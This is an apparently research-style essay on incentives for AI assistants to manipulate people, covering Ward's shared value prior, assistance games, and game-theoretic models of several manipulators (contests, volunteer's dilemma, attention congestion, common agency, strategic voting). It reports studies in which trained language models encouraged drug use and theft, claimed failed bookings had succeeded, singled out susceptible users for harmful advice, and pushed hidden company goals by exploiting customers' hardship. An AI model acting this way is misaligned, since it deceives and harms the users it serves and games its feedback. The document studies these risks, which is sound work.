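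The prior has a much larger effect on what Maya's assistant expects Tom's assistant to make. If Tom speaks, his assistant will almost always make the type Maya wants, which is worth about 67 to her. If he keeps quiet, it will make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. The threat that gained her 5 on average now loses her about 17.5. So the prior removes the incentive mainly because it implies that Maya benefits when Tom gets what he wants.

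The margin is much smaller if Tom's assistant also has the prior. When Tom is silent, his assistant can then use what Maya says to guess what he wants, and it still makes the type she prefers. The threat now lowers her utility by only about 0.2 on average, so even a small side benefit could make the threat worthwhile.

The prior also depends on Maya benefiting from every vaccine, whoever makes it. If she and Tom both needed the last dose of the same vaccine, their interests would conflict because they wanted the same thing. Her assistant would then have more reason to hinder Tom if it assumed that he wanted what she wanted.

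### What manipulation hides from an observer

Ward's post also includes a theorem about what manipulation does to reward learning. Let *m*(*T*) be the policy that an observer sees a target *T* follow. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The manipulator can make the target follow any policy, so the observer sees only *m*(*T*).
2. The manipulator does not care which target follows which policy, so *m*(*T*) stays the same if the target is different.

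Under these assumptions, an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from its behaviour. By the first assumption, *m*(*T*) is the observer's only evidence, and by the second, *m*(*T*) would have been the same if the target's utility function had been different.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the second assumption, that the manipulator treats different targets the same way. Indifference alone would not be enough, since an indifferent manipulator might still happen to treat them differently. Ward points out that real manipulators may have only partial control, in which case less information is lost.

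Ward also remarks that this problem can arise even if nobody manipulates the target, as long as the observer does not know whether someone has. The observer then cannot be certain what the target prefers, but can still learn something from what the target does. Suppose the observer thinks that Tom is equally likely to prefer either type, and that there is a 50% chance that someone is forcing him to ask for type one. If he asks for type one, the probability that he really prefers it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, rather than to 1 as it would without the suspicion.

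Behaviour becomes informative again if some targets are easier to push into certain behaviour than others and the observer knows this. Suppose Maya's assistant makes a weaker threat, to destroy vaccines worth 10 to Tom. If *θ*ₜ is 0.2, speaking gains him 22, so he speaks anyway. If *θ*ₜ is 0.4, it gains him only 4, so he keeps quiet. His silence shows that he has no strong preference. Ward and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their proposal, because an agent that can learn from its own threats need not choose between observing and manipulating.

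### Does the protection last?

Rohin Shah commented on the post that the prior is a temporary solution at best. An AI observes people because it is uncertain about its goal. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to observe them and may start to manipulate them.

The vaccine game shows how quickly the value of observation can fall. The table gives the average amount by which hearing Tom improves what Maya's assistant makes for her, if the prior is correct:

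| What the assistant already knows about Maya | Value of hearing Tom |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.4 |
| Which type she prefers | 0.09 |
| Her exact weight | 0 |

But an agent that gains nothing from observing a target won't always manipulate it. Suppose the assistant knows that Maya's weight is 0.9. Tom's weight must then be above 0.84, so if he speaks, his assistant will make 90 of type one. Silencing him would leave her 31 worse off. The threat benefits her only if her weight is between 4/9 and 5/9, because she then wants 50 of each type, while Tom's assistant will make 90 of one type if it hears from him. Shah's objection is therefore strongest when people benefit little from one another's success.

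Ward accepted the objection and suggested keeping the AI uncertain for longer. For example, designers could assume that people are themselves unsure what they want, or that their preferences change over time and between situations. This would give the AI a reason to keep observing. But the AI would never become sure enough to act on everything it has learned, so it would lose some of the benefit of learning.

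### What if the prior is false?

Shah was also wary of building a possibly false assumption into an AI. Suppose Maya, whose weight is 0.9, has said nothing yet, and her assistant hears Tom ask for type two. With the prior, the assistant makes 90 of type two, which are worth 9 to her. Without the prior, it would make 50 of each type, which are worth 50 to her.

A false prior can also help. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.2, both people speak, and both assistants have the prior. Each assistant hears the disagreement, wrongly concludes that its user is almost indifferent, and makes 50 of each type. Maya and Tom then get 100 each. Without the false belief, they would get 90 each, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each team does better by making 90 of its own preferred type, whatever the other does.

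Ward and colleagues consider the prior realistic in broad domains and argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt it, since a correct prior lets their AI learn from more people. People do agree about many things, such as not wanting to be ill, but we think this argument is weakest when they disagree, which is when the incentive to manipulate is greatest and the prior is most needed. In his reply to Shah, Ward said he was not sure he endorsed the prior. He still thought it was the right type of solution, because it changes the training environment in a way that might encourage cooperation, and he had found it hard to think of a more robust one.

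### Can observation itself do harm?

An AI that values information about a person may try very hard to get it. Ward and colleagues warn that it could treat the person as an "information pump" and interrogate them.

Even an AI that fully shares a person's goals may interfere with that person to learn about them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied assistance games in which neither the person nor the AI sees everything. They proved that if the person makes the choice with the best immediate result, the AI may have to hide information from them to find out what they prefer. Suppose a traveller always books the hotel with the best reviews. Her bookings don't show whether she prefers the beach or the city, but if her assistant hides the reviews, her next booking might show it.

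Emmons and colleagues also proved that this incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the AI what they prefer. That is encouraging for the traveller, whose assistant could just ask, but less so for Tom, because Maya's assistant does not work for him and he may have good reason not to answer.

An AI might also observe someone first so that it can use what it learns to manipulate them later. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each person wants, but warns that a model that understands someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could work out which arguments and appeals would influence them most.

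### What happens with many people?

Another commenter on Ward's post pointed out that an AI can learn from some people and manipulate the rest. It needs only enough honest people to be sure what its own user wants, and it still has the original incentive to poison the others. Suppose an AI estimates what people want by averaging their independent answers. The second answer halves the variance of the estimate, while the hundred-and-first reduces it by about 1%. If silencing any one person brings a fixed gain, that gain eventually exceeds the value of one more answer.

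Ward agreed and said he had not considered this. He added that several potential manipulators would face a social dilemma, since any one of them could, by manipulating the target, spoil its behaviour as a source of information for the others.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

An AI can gain by manipulating a person even if there is no other AI to influence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that pursue a goal while still learning it from people. Such an agent can gain by steering the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent can push it towards a preferred goal, and "uninfluenceable" if what the agent learns depends only on facts outside its control. With a riggable process, an agent may follow a policy that is certain to do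 worse than another policy by every goal it is considering.

An uninfluenceable learning process would remove the agent's incentive to manipulate its own user, but it would not protect Tom. Even if his assistant had no way to influence what it learns, Maya's assistant could still change what he says.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the single-AI incentive on language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, to get good ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated model.

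The simulated conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and were of four kinds:

- In therapy conversations, users described problems such as addiction or anger. Some of them gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping their medication, and were pleased afterwards if they did it.
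- In political conversations, users hinted at their views and asked for the model's opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. In the 2024 version of their paper, Williams and colleagues report similar results with models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

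They then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model could see notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to behave harmfully towards them and appropriately towards almost everyone else. For example, a restaurant owner called Mateo said that he had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model helped him look for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as easily influenced by the chatbot.

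The model did not need such obvious clues. In one follow-up, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this difference. In two harder versions, half of the users were susceptible, and their opening messages differed from the others' only subtly or not at all. About 75% of the model's conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with the others.

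Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and flattery, but those tests had already mostly failed to detect the problem. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

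The model's written reasoning almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

These experiments support the claim that a system will learn to influence the source of its reward when doing so increases that reward. They are also relevant to the commenter's worry about many people, because the model treated most users well and picked out a few to exploit. But it treated the other 98% well because they gave better ratings to good advice, not because it was protecting them as a source of information.

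The experiments do not test the choice between observing and manipulating. Williams and colleagues rewarded the model for the user's rating, whereas an assistance game would reward it for the user's actual payoff, so an honest rating brought the model no more reward than a manipulated one. The model observed its users, but used what it saw to decide whom to manipulate.

No second AI was learning from the same users either, so the model had nothing to gain by changing what another system learned. To test the principle, researchers could give two people an assistant each and let one assistant interfere with the other's user. They could vary how similar the two people's preferences were and how much the interfering assistant already knew about its own user. If Ward and colleagues are right, it should interfere less when the preferences are similar and more when it has little left to learn. The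 users in Williams and colleagues' study were also simulated, and training a model repeatedly on real people's reactions in such situations would be expensive and ethically difficult.

### Later evidence

Some evidence suggests that real users reward behaviour that could disempower them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. A classifier flagged conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their view of reality. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. A model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to produce more conversations of this kind, although the comparison doesn't show that users liked the disempowering content itself.

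Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested what happens when a company gives its assistant a hidden goal. They asked 15 models to recommend one of two options in everyday situations, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher from an airline. They then told each model to get the customer to take the other option. Each model's advice without the goal serves as a clear baseline, although that advice may not be best for the customer.

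Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% without the goal to 54.1% with it. Jiang and colleagues compared customers who mentioned a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", with customers who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". When given the goal, the nine open models were more likely to cite the customer's statement as a reason to take the worse option if it mentioned a difficulty, by 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. Twelve models exploited at least one of these difficulties.

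As in Williams and colleagues' experiments, the models used what they learned about people to manipulate them. But a capable model won't necessarily do this. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, however the instruction was worded. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether customers would have followed the advice, and each customer dealt with a single assistant.

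*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to a test with rivals. El and Zou trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In each round, 20 simulated readers compared two messages about the same subject, and the model learned from the one that most of them preferred. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in each model, and it increased in nine of the ten cases. For example, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell for the other.

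El and Zou attribute the increases to competition, but each round was in effect a choice between two drafts from the same model, and no comparison group learned from ratings of single messages. The same harm might have appeared without competition, as it did when Williams and colleagues rewarded one model for pleasing its users.

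## What happens when several agents could manipulate the same target?

When several agents could influence the same target, what each gains depends on what the others do. Ward said in the comments on the post by Ward and colleagues that several potential manipulators would face a kind of social dilemma, but he did not describe the game.

### Observe or manipulate?

Suppose a third person, Lena, joins Maya and Tom in the vaccine game and has an assistant of her own. Her assistant and Maya's can each either observe what Tom says or manipulate him. The payoffs below are invented and do not come from Ward's work. If both assistants observe, each learns something worth 3. If only one manipulates Tom, it gets *t*, while the other learns nothing and gets 0. If both manipulate him, they partly undo each other's work and get 1 each.

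| | Lena's assistant observes | Lena's assistant manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's assistant observes | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| Maya's assistant manipulates | *t*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *t* is 4, these are the payoffs from Rosa and Carl's prisoner's dilemma, so both assistants manipulate Tom. If *t* is 2, they are the payoffs from the stag hunt, so both observing is an equilibrium, but so is both manipulating.

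*Fairness over Equality* (2026) distinguishes two motives for defecting in such games. Greed is present if exploiting a cooperator yields more utility than cooperating with one, and fear is present if defecting against a defector yields more utility than being exploited. The assistants have both motives to manipulate Tom when *t* is 4, but only fear when *t* is 2.

For a single assistant, the principle that Ward and colleagues propose is enough to predict what happens: it observes if observing is worth more than manipulating. With two assistants, the value of observing depends on whether the other one leaves Tom alone. Let *v* be what each assistant learns if both observe, which was 3 above. An assistant that thinks the other will observe with probability *p* expects *pv* if it observes and *pt* + (1 − *p*) if it manipulates. If *v* is greater than *t*, it should observe when

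*p* > 1/(*v* − *t* + 1).

Suppose *t* is 4. If *v* is 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the assistant should always manipulate. If *v* is 5, the game is a stag hunt, and the assistant should observe if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to observe. If *v* is 13, that threshold falls to 10%. The threshold never reaches zero, because an assistant that is sure the other will manipulate Tom gets 0 by observing and 1 by manipulating, however large *v* is. Making observation more valuable, as the shared value prior is meant to do, can therefore create a good equilibrium in which both assistants observe, but both manipulating remains an equilibrium too.

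A fine of more than 1 for manipulating Tom would remove the incentive to do so, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. Another way is to ensure that an observer still learns something when the other assistant manipulates Tom. Suppose Tom wrote down his preferences beforehand, and reading them is worth 1.5 to an observer whose rival manipulates him. With *v* at 3 and *t* at 2, observing is then best whatever the other assistant does. With *t* at 4, observing is best if the other assistant manipulates Tom, but manipulating him is still best if the other observes. The game becomes a version of chicken, with two equilibria without randomness. In each, one assistant manipulates Tom and the other observes and reads the record.

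Ward's definition can miss the harm in the prisoner's dilemma version, as it did with the two swindlers after the same savings. If one manipulator harms Tom as much as two do, neither assistant has a manipulation incentive under the definition, even though Tom would be better off if both observed him.

### More agents, more fear

Now suppose ten assistants could manipulate Tom, and observing is worth 3 if all ten observe and 0 otherwise. An assistant that manipulates him gets 2 if the other nine observe and 1 if any of them also manipulates him. An assistant should observe only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will observe is above 50%. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to observe, each must be more than about 93% likely to do so, compared with 50% when there was only one other assistant.

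Experiments with people show how much group size can matter. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reviews tests of a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. In his version, the players cannot talk to one another. Each earns 90 cents if they all choose level 7 and 30 cents if they all choose level 1, but a player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

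By the fifth round, all the players were choosing level 7 in 86% of the 37 pairs, but in only 18% of the 27 groups of three and in none of the groups of six or more. In all 14 groups with at least eight members, at least one player was choosing level 1.

Weber then tried starting with two people and adding others until there were 12. When the newcomers knew how earlier rounds had gone, several groups stayed above the lowest level, and some kept everyone at level 7. All the groups with uninformed newcomers ended up at the lowest level, and so did the groups that began with 12 people. A public record of how each assistant has treated Tom might help too, especially if new assistants join gradually. But the record would only make the assistants less afraid of one another, so it would not stop them from manipulating him if *t* were 4.

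The participants were students, and AI systems may behave differently. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were testing AI systems in isolation, and recommended testing for manipulation in settings with several agents.

### When the manipulators want the same thing

So far, each manipulator has wanted something different from the target. Sometimes they all want the same thing, and any one of them can bring it about alone. Suppose several property developers own land on a flood plain, and all would profit if a planning officer believed it never floods. One forged survey would convince her, but forging it is expensive and risky, so each developer would rather leave it to someone else.

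This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game that *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced to study how groups fail to produce something all their members want. The *n* developers choose at the same time whether to forge a survey. Each developer gains *b* if the officer is deceived, and anyone who forges a survey bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

In the symmetric equilibrium, every developer does nothing with the same probability *q*. A developer who forges a survey gets *b* − *c* for certain. One who does nothing gets *b* unless all the others do nothing too, which has probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. The developers are willing to choose at random only if both options are worth the same:

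*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.

The probability that nobody acts is *q*ⁿ, which equals (*c*/*b*)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. If the cost is half the benefit, the results are:

| Number of developers | Chance that a given developer forges a survey | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Adding developers makes each of them less likely to act. For any one developer, the chance that none of the others will forge a survey is *c*/*b*, or 50% here, regardless of the group's size. The officer escapes if this developer also does nothing. In a group of two, each developer does nothing half the time, so the officer escapes 25% of the time. In a group of ten, each does nothing 93% of the time, so the officer escapes about 46% of the time.

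Diekmann linked the game to the "diffusion of responsibility" among bystanders in an emergency, where everyone waits for someone else to help. The same inaction benefits the planning officer. A lone developer would certainly deceive her, but if ten developers cannot coordinate, the chance that at least one deceives her is only 54%.

This protection can never exceed *c*/*b*, so it almost disappears when manipulation costs little compared with its benefit. If the cost were a tenth of the benefit, the officer would escape ten developers less than 8% of the time. The protection also depends on the developers not talking to one another. The game has other equilibria in which exactly one developer forges a survey and the rest rely on it. Each developer would rather someone else did it, but they could draw lots or share the cost. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, ten developers together gain 20 from a forgery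 that costs 1.

Some people also like to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a group except one unlucky member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up part of their bonus, $1 or $4 depending on the session, so that the unlucky member received as much as the volunteer had left. Only one volunteer had to pay, so most people had a reason to wait. But between 15% and 36% of participants wanted to go first. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the organisers named the donors, and lowest when it cost $4 and nobody was named.

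If 15% of developers were like this, a group of ten would include at least one about 80% of the time, so the officer would escape at most 20% of the time. Bergstrom and colleagues studied people who were helping someone, and forging a survey may be less satisfying. But a political activist who spreads a false rumour may believe it is a good deed and be proud to do it.

### When the manipulators want opposite things

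If the manipulators want different things from the target, none of them can rely on the others, and each has a reason to try harder. Economists call this a contest. In a Tullock contest, rivals spend money or effort to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Corchón applies such models to lobbying, lawsuits, advertising by political parties and bids for contracts in *The theory of contests*. Sellers who compete to steer a language model's recommendations are in a similar position.

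Suppose *n* builders want a contract worth *V* to whoever gets it, and each spends *x* on misleading the official who will award it. Spending a little more raises a builder's chance of winning. The expected gain from one more unit of spending is *V* times the others' spending, divided by the square of everyone's spending. A builder should keep spending until this gain falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. If all the builders spend the same amount, the others spend (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*, so

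*V*(*n* − 1)*x*/(*nx*)² = 1, which gives *x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

Together they spend *nx* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. If the contract is worth 100, the results are:

| Number of builders | Each spends | Total spending | Each builder's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each builder spends less as the number of rivals grows, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the contract. Every builder still has the same chance of winning as if nobody had spent anything. With two builders, a ban on misleading the official would raise each one's expected profit from 25 to 50.

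The builders bear this waste themselves, at least at first. The official bears none of it, but the town she works for may still lose if the contest affects her decision. Suppose the better of two builders would be worth 10 to the town and the worse one 4. If nobody misled the official, she would choose the better builder. If both builders mislead her equally hard, she is equally likely to choose either, and the town's expected gain falls from 10 to 7.

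The two builders do the same thing, but a test based on the town's utility classifies their actions differently. If the worse builder dropped out, the better one would win for almost nothing and the town would get 10 instead of 7, so the worse builder's tricks count as manipulation. The better builder's tricks count as cooperation, because the town would get 4 instead of 7 if that builder dropped out. A second rival's dishonesty can leave the target better off when one rival is already misleading it.

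Unequal rivals may disagree about a ban. Corchón shows that if two rivals have the same costs and one values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other, the rival who values it more does better in the contest than with a 50% chance of getting the prize without competing. For example, if the prize is worth 3 to one rival and 1 to the other, the stronger rival expects a profit of about 1.69 from the contest and 1.5 from a coin toss. So a target who wants to stop the contest may get help from the weaker rivals but not from the strongest.

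Each side in a contest may also be a group, such as the landlords and tenants who lobby a council about rents. The members of each group are then tempted, like the property developers, to leave the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that this gives small groups an advantage. Corchón reports that whether it does depends on the prize and on how hard each additional hour of work is. If every member of the winning group enjoys the full benefit, and each additional hour is harder than the last, the larger group does more work in total, although each of its members does less. If the winners have to divide the prize, and every hour is equally hard, the smaller group does more. A small group might therefore lobby a council more than a large one when the members want money, but less when they want a law that benefits them all.

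The formula gives a benchmark but does not reliably predict what real rivals will spend. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports that people in experiments often spend more than the equilibrium amount, and sometimes more in total than the prize is worth. Outside the laboratory, estimated spending tends to be low compared with the prize, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. Leppälä (2021) suggests in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* that one reason could be that several interest groups often win at once.

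### When the manipulators use up the target's attention

Real targets can stop listening, which the contest leaves out because it assumes they simply respond to effort. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) treats a person's attention as a common resource, like a fishery open to any boat. Each sender considers the benefit of its own message but not the harm of making other messages less likely to be read. The paper reports that 46% of bulk mail in the United States went unopened.

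In their model, each sender pays a cost *γ* to send one message and earns a profit only if the person reads it. She can't tell which messages are worth reading before she opens them, so she opens some at random. If she receives *n* messages and reads *φ* of them, each has a chance of *φ*/*n*. Firms keep sending messages until the least profitable sender only just covers its costs:

(*φ*/*n*) × *π*(*n*) = *γ*,

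where *π*(*n*) is what that sender would earn from being read.

Suppose a woman reads ten messages a day. A hundred firms could write to her, and their profits from being read range evenly from 40 down to 0. If sending a message costs 1, 80 firms write, and she reads one message in eight. The firms' average profit from being read is 24, so the ten messages she reads earn them 240. They spend 80 on sending, which leaves 160.

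If the government taxes each message by 3, sending one costs 4, and only the 50 most profitable firms still write. She reads ten of their messages, one in five, and these earn 300. The firms keep 100 after paying for sending and the tax, and the government collects 150, so the total is 250 instead of 160. Anderson and de Palma prove that under congestion, a small tax always raises this total if the more profitable messages are at least as useful to the reader as the rest. If they are more useful, she gains too and has a reason to read more.

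Manipulation changes this result because someone who falls for a swindle is worse off for having read the message. Anderson and de Palma assume that reading a message never leaves the reader worse off, apart from the effort, because she can ignore any offer she does not like. Suppose instead that the five most profitable firms are swindlers, and the woman loses 30 each time she reads one of their messages. Before the tax, she reads each of them with a probability of one in eight and expects to lose 18.75 a day. After the tax, the probability is one in five and she expects to lose 30. Her expected loss rises because the tax drives out less profitable but honest firms that competed with the swindlers for her attention.

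Without the tax, congestion gives her some protection. She reads only ten messages a day, however many arrive, so the number of swindles she reads depends on their share of the total. If a tenth are swindles, she reads one a day on average, whether she receives 50 messages or 500. But she also misses most of the honest messages that would have been useful to her.

The target could refuse all messages, as Americans can refuse sales calls by joining the national Do Not Call list. Anderson and de Palma conclude that too many people opt out, because they ignore the profits that senders lose. Anderson and de Palma give a swindler's profit the same weight as an honest firm's. Anyone who leaves out the profits from manipulation may conclude that too few people opt out.

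Senders can also use up attention by sending more than one message each. In a related paper on "shouting to be heard", Anderson and de Palma find that a few senders may send many messages each, or many senders may send only a few. All the senders would prefer less shouting, and raising the cost of messages can make them all better off. Competition between the websites and channels that carry advertising doesn't necessarily help either. Anderson and Peitz (2023) find in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity* that smaller platforms show more advertising because they bear less of the congestion it causes. In some cases, a new platform leaves consumers worse off, even though it gives them more choice.

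Trust can run out, like attention. Suppose ten charities write to the same donor, and each lie she discovers makes her less willing to believe any of them, so that every charity loses 1. A charity that gains 3 from a lie loses only 1, so it gains 2 overall, while the other nine lose 9 between them. If all ten charities lie, each gains 3 and loses 10. The donor loses too, because she may no longer believe a true appeal. This is close to Ward's original point, though his manipulators damage what others can learn from the target rather than the target's willingness to listen.

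### When the principals pay the target

Agents who want to influence someone can also offer payment. Economists call a person who offers such incentives a principal, and they use the term common agency when several principals try to influence the same target. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two kinds. In delegated common agency, several parties choose to hand a decision to the same person, as when manufacturers sell through one broker. In intrinsic common agency, someone already has the right to make a decision that affects others, such as a firm whose choices matter to both the state and federal governments that tax it.

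In their model, the principals see only the result of the target's action. Each offers a schedule of payments that depends on the result. The target adds up all the offers and either chooses an action or refuses to take part. The utility it would get by refusing is its reservation utility, and it will not accept less.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that whatever action the target takes in equilibrium, the principals together pay the least that would get it to take that action. Each principal can cancel the others' offers with opposite ones of its own and then propose a new overall schedule, so if a cheaper schedule produced the same action, one of the principals would switch to it and keep the savings.

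The principals may still get the wrong action. Competing does not hurt them if, by cooperating, they could have got their ideal action at the same cost as if they could see what the target did. Otherwise, they generally do worse than if they cooperated.

Bernheim and Whinston's companion paper, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), shows how the target can gain from rivalry. In one example, a seller has two items and does not care who gets them. Bidder A values the first item at 6, the second at 5 and the pair at 8. Bidder B values the first at 5, the second at 6 and the pair at 7. The total value is highest, at 12, if each bidder gets the item it values more.

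The game has many equilibria. In one, A gets the first item for 1 and B gets the second for 2, so the seller receives 3. In another, neither bidder makes a serious offer for a single item, so A gets both for 7. The seller does better in the second case, though the total is only 8. In the six equilibria that Bernheim and Whinston list, the seller receives between 3 and 7. The target gets this money, so it is not wasted, unlike the builders' spending on misleading the official.

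Neither bidder alone is responsible for the seller's gain. If A withdrew after both had made offers, the seller could get the same amount from B. But if B had known from the start that A would not bid, B could have offered almost nothing. A's presence therefore helps the seller by making B bid more, and A has a cooperation incentive under Ward's definition.

Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues (2021) would nevertheless call such payments manipulation. In *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost*, they use the word for any costly change that one player makes to the others' payoffs, including a donation.

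If a target can refuse every offer and be as well off as if nobody had approached it, it cannot lose by accepting an offer it understands. Its willingness to take part is then good evidence that the principals have not manipulated it. But a target may also take part because the principals have made refusing worse than being left alone, as the mugger's victim does when he hands over his wallet. Suppose a firm would earn 100 without taxes, and two governments tax it until it earns only 5. It stays in business because closing would leave it with nothing, but it is 95 worse off than if neither had taxed it.

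The target also has to understand the offers. A worker who takes a job for a bonus the employer never intends to pay agreed willingly, but only because of the lie. Payments that benefit the target may also harm someone else. If two builders bribe an official for a contract, their influence on her counts as cooperation because she gains, but the town may get the worse builder.

These structures can occur together. Two groups of lobbyists may compete while the members of each group leave the work to one another, and all of them may be wearing out the same official's patience. The table covers each structure separately, for manipulators who do not coordinate.

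| Structure | The manipulators' problem | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Each can observe or manipulate | One manipulator spoils what the others could have learned | Safe only if observing pays and each agent expects the others to observe |
| All want the same thing, and one act is enough | Each waits for someone else to pay the cost | Sometimes escapes, and more often when there are more manipulators |
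| They want opposite things | Their spending largely cancels out | Does not pay for the spending, but may make a worse decision |
| They share the target's attention or trust | Each message or lie makes the others less effective | Reads only some of the manipulative messages, but misses or disbelieves useful ones |
| They pay the target | Each has to compete with the others' offers | Gains if it understands the offers and could have refused them at no loss |

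## What if the shared target is a vote or a learning system?

The officials, donors and sellers in the last section had utilities that a manipulator could raise or lower. A voting rule also responds to what several people do, but it has no utility. Voting theorists still say it can be manipulated, and they used the term long before Ward defined manipulation as lowering a target's utility. They mean that voters can misreport, or state false preferences to get a result they like better.

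Suppose five people share an office, and the thermostat uses the average of the temperatures they ask for. They want 18, 19, 20, 22 and 24 degrees, so honest requests give 20.6. The one who wants 24 can get it by asking for 41. If the thermostat instead uses the middle request, she gets 20 whether she asks for 24 or 41. A false request from anyone in the office either leaves the middle at 20 or moves it further from what that person wants. Nobody can gain by misreporting, so the rule is strategyproof.

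### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Few voting rules are like the second thermostat. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1973 and 1975, for rules that meet these conditions:

- The rule picks one winner from at least three alternatives, without using chance.
- Every alternative can win, given the right votes.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose favourite always wins.
- Voters may rank the alternatives in any order.

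For every such rule, there is at least one situation in which a voter gets a better result by misreporting while everyone else votes honestly.

The theorem fails without these conditions. With two alternatives and majority voting, voting for the one you like less can only help it win. A dictator has no reason to lie. The theorem doesn't apply to the middle-request thermostat because each person has one ideal temperature and likes a temperature less the further it is from that ideal.

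*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved that such situations are common enough to matter when there are three alternatives, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to choosing between only two of them. Under other rules, even a random misreport by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of succeeding.

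### An election with eleven voters

Suppose eleven voters rank three candidates. Under the Borda count, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | b | c |
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 1 | c | a | b |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

If everyone votes honestly, a gets 12 points, b gets 13 and c gets 8, so b wins. The five voters in the top row prefer a. They already give a as many points as they can, but each can move a point from b to c by ranking b last.

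| How many of the five rank b last | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 | 8 | b |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 9 | a and b tie |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | a |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 | a |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 12 | a and c tie |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 13 | c |

If two or three of them misreport, they get their favourite. If all five do, they get the candidate they like least.

### Who does a misreport harm?

When two of the five misreport, a wins instead of b. Six of the eleven voters prefer this result, and the other five are worse off. The voting rule has no preferences, so the misreporting cannot make it worse off.

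The voters who misreport have manipulated the election in the older sense, but Ward's definition does not count this as manipulation because they have no manipulation incentive over anyone. The five losers are worse off but do not act differently, because everyone votes at the same time. An official who counts the votes acts differently, by announcing a instead of b, but loses nothing if they only want to apply the rule correctly.

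Under the Borda count, a misreport that changes the winner always harms somebody. If all eleven voters had preferred the new winner to the old one, the new winner would have had more points before the misreport. Under other rules, a misreport can change the winner without harming anyone, for example by settling a choice between two results that everyone else likes equally.

### Safe strategic voting

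Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, call the failure of all five voters "overshooting". They study voters who share preferences and consider the same misreport, while everyone else votes honestly. A misreport is safe if the result is never worse for these voters than the honest result, however many of them join in.

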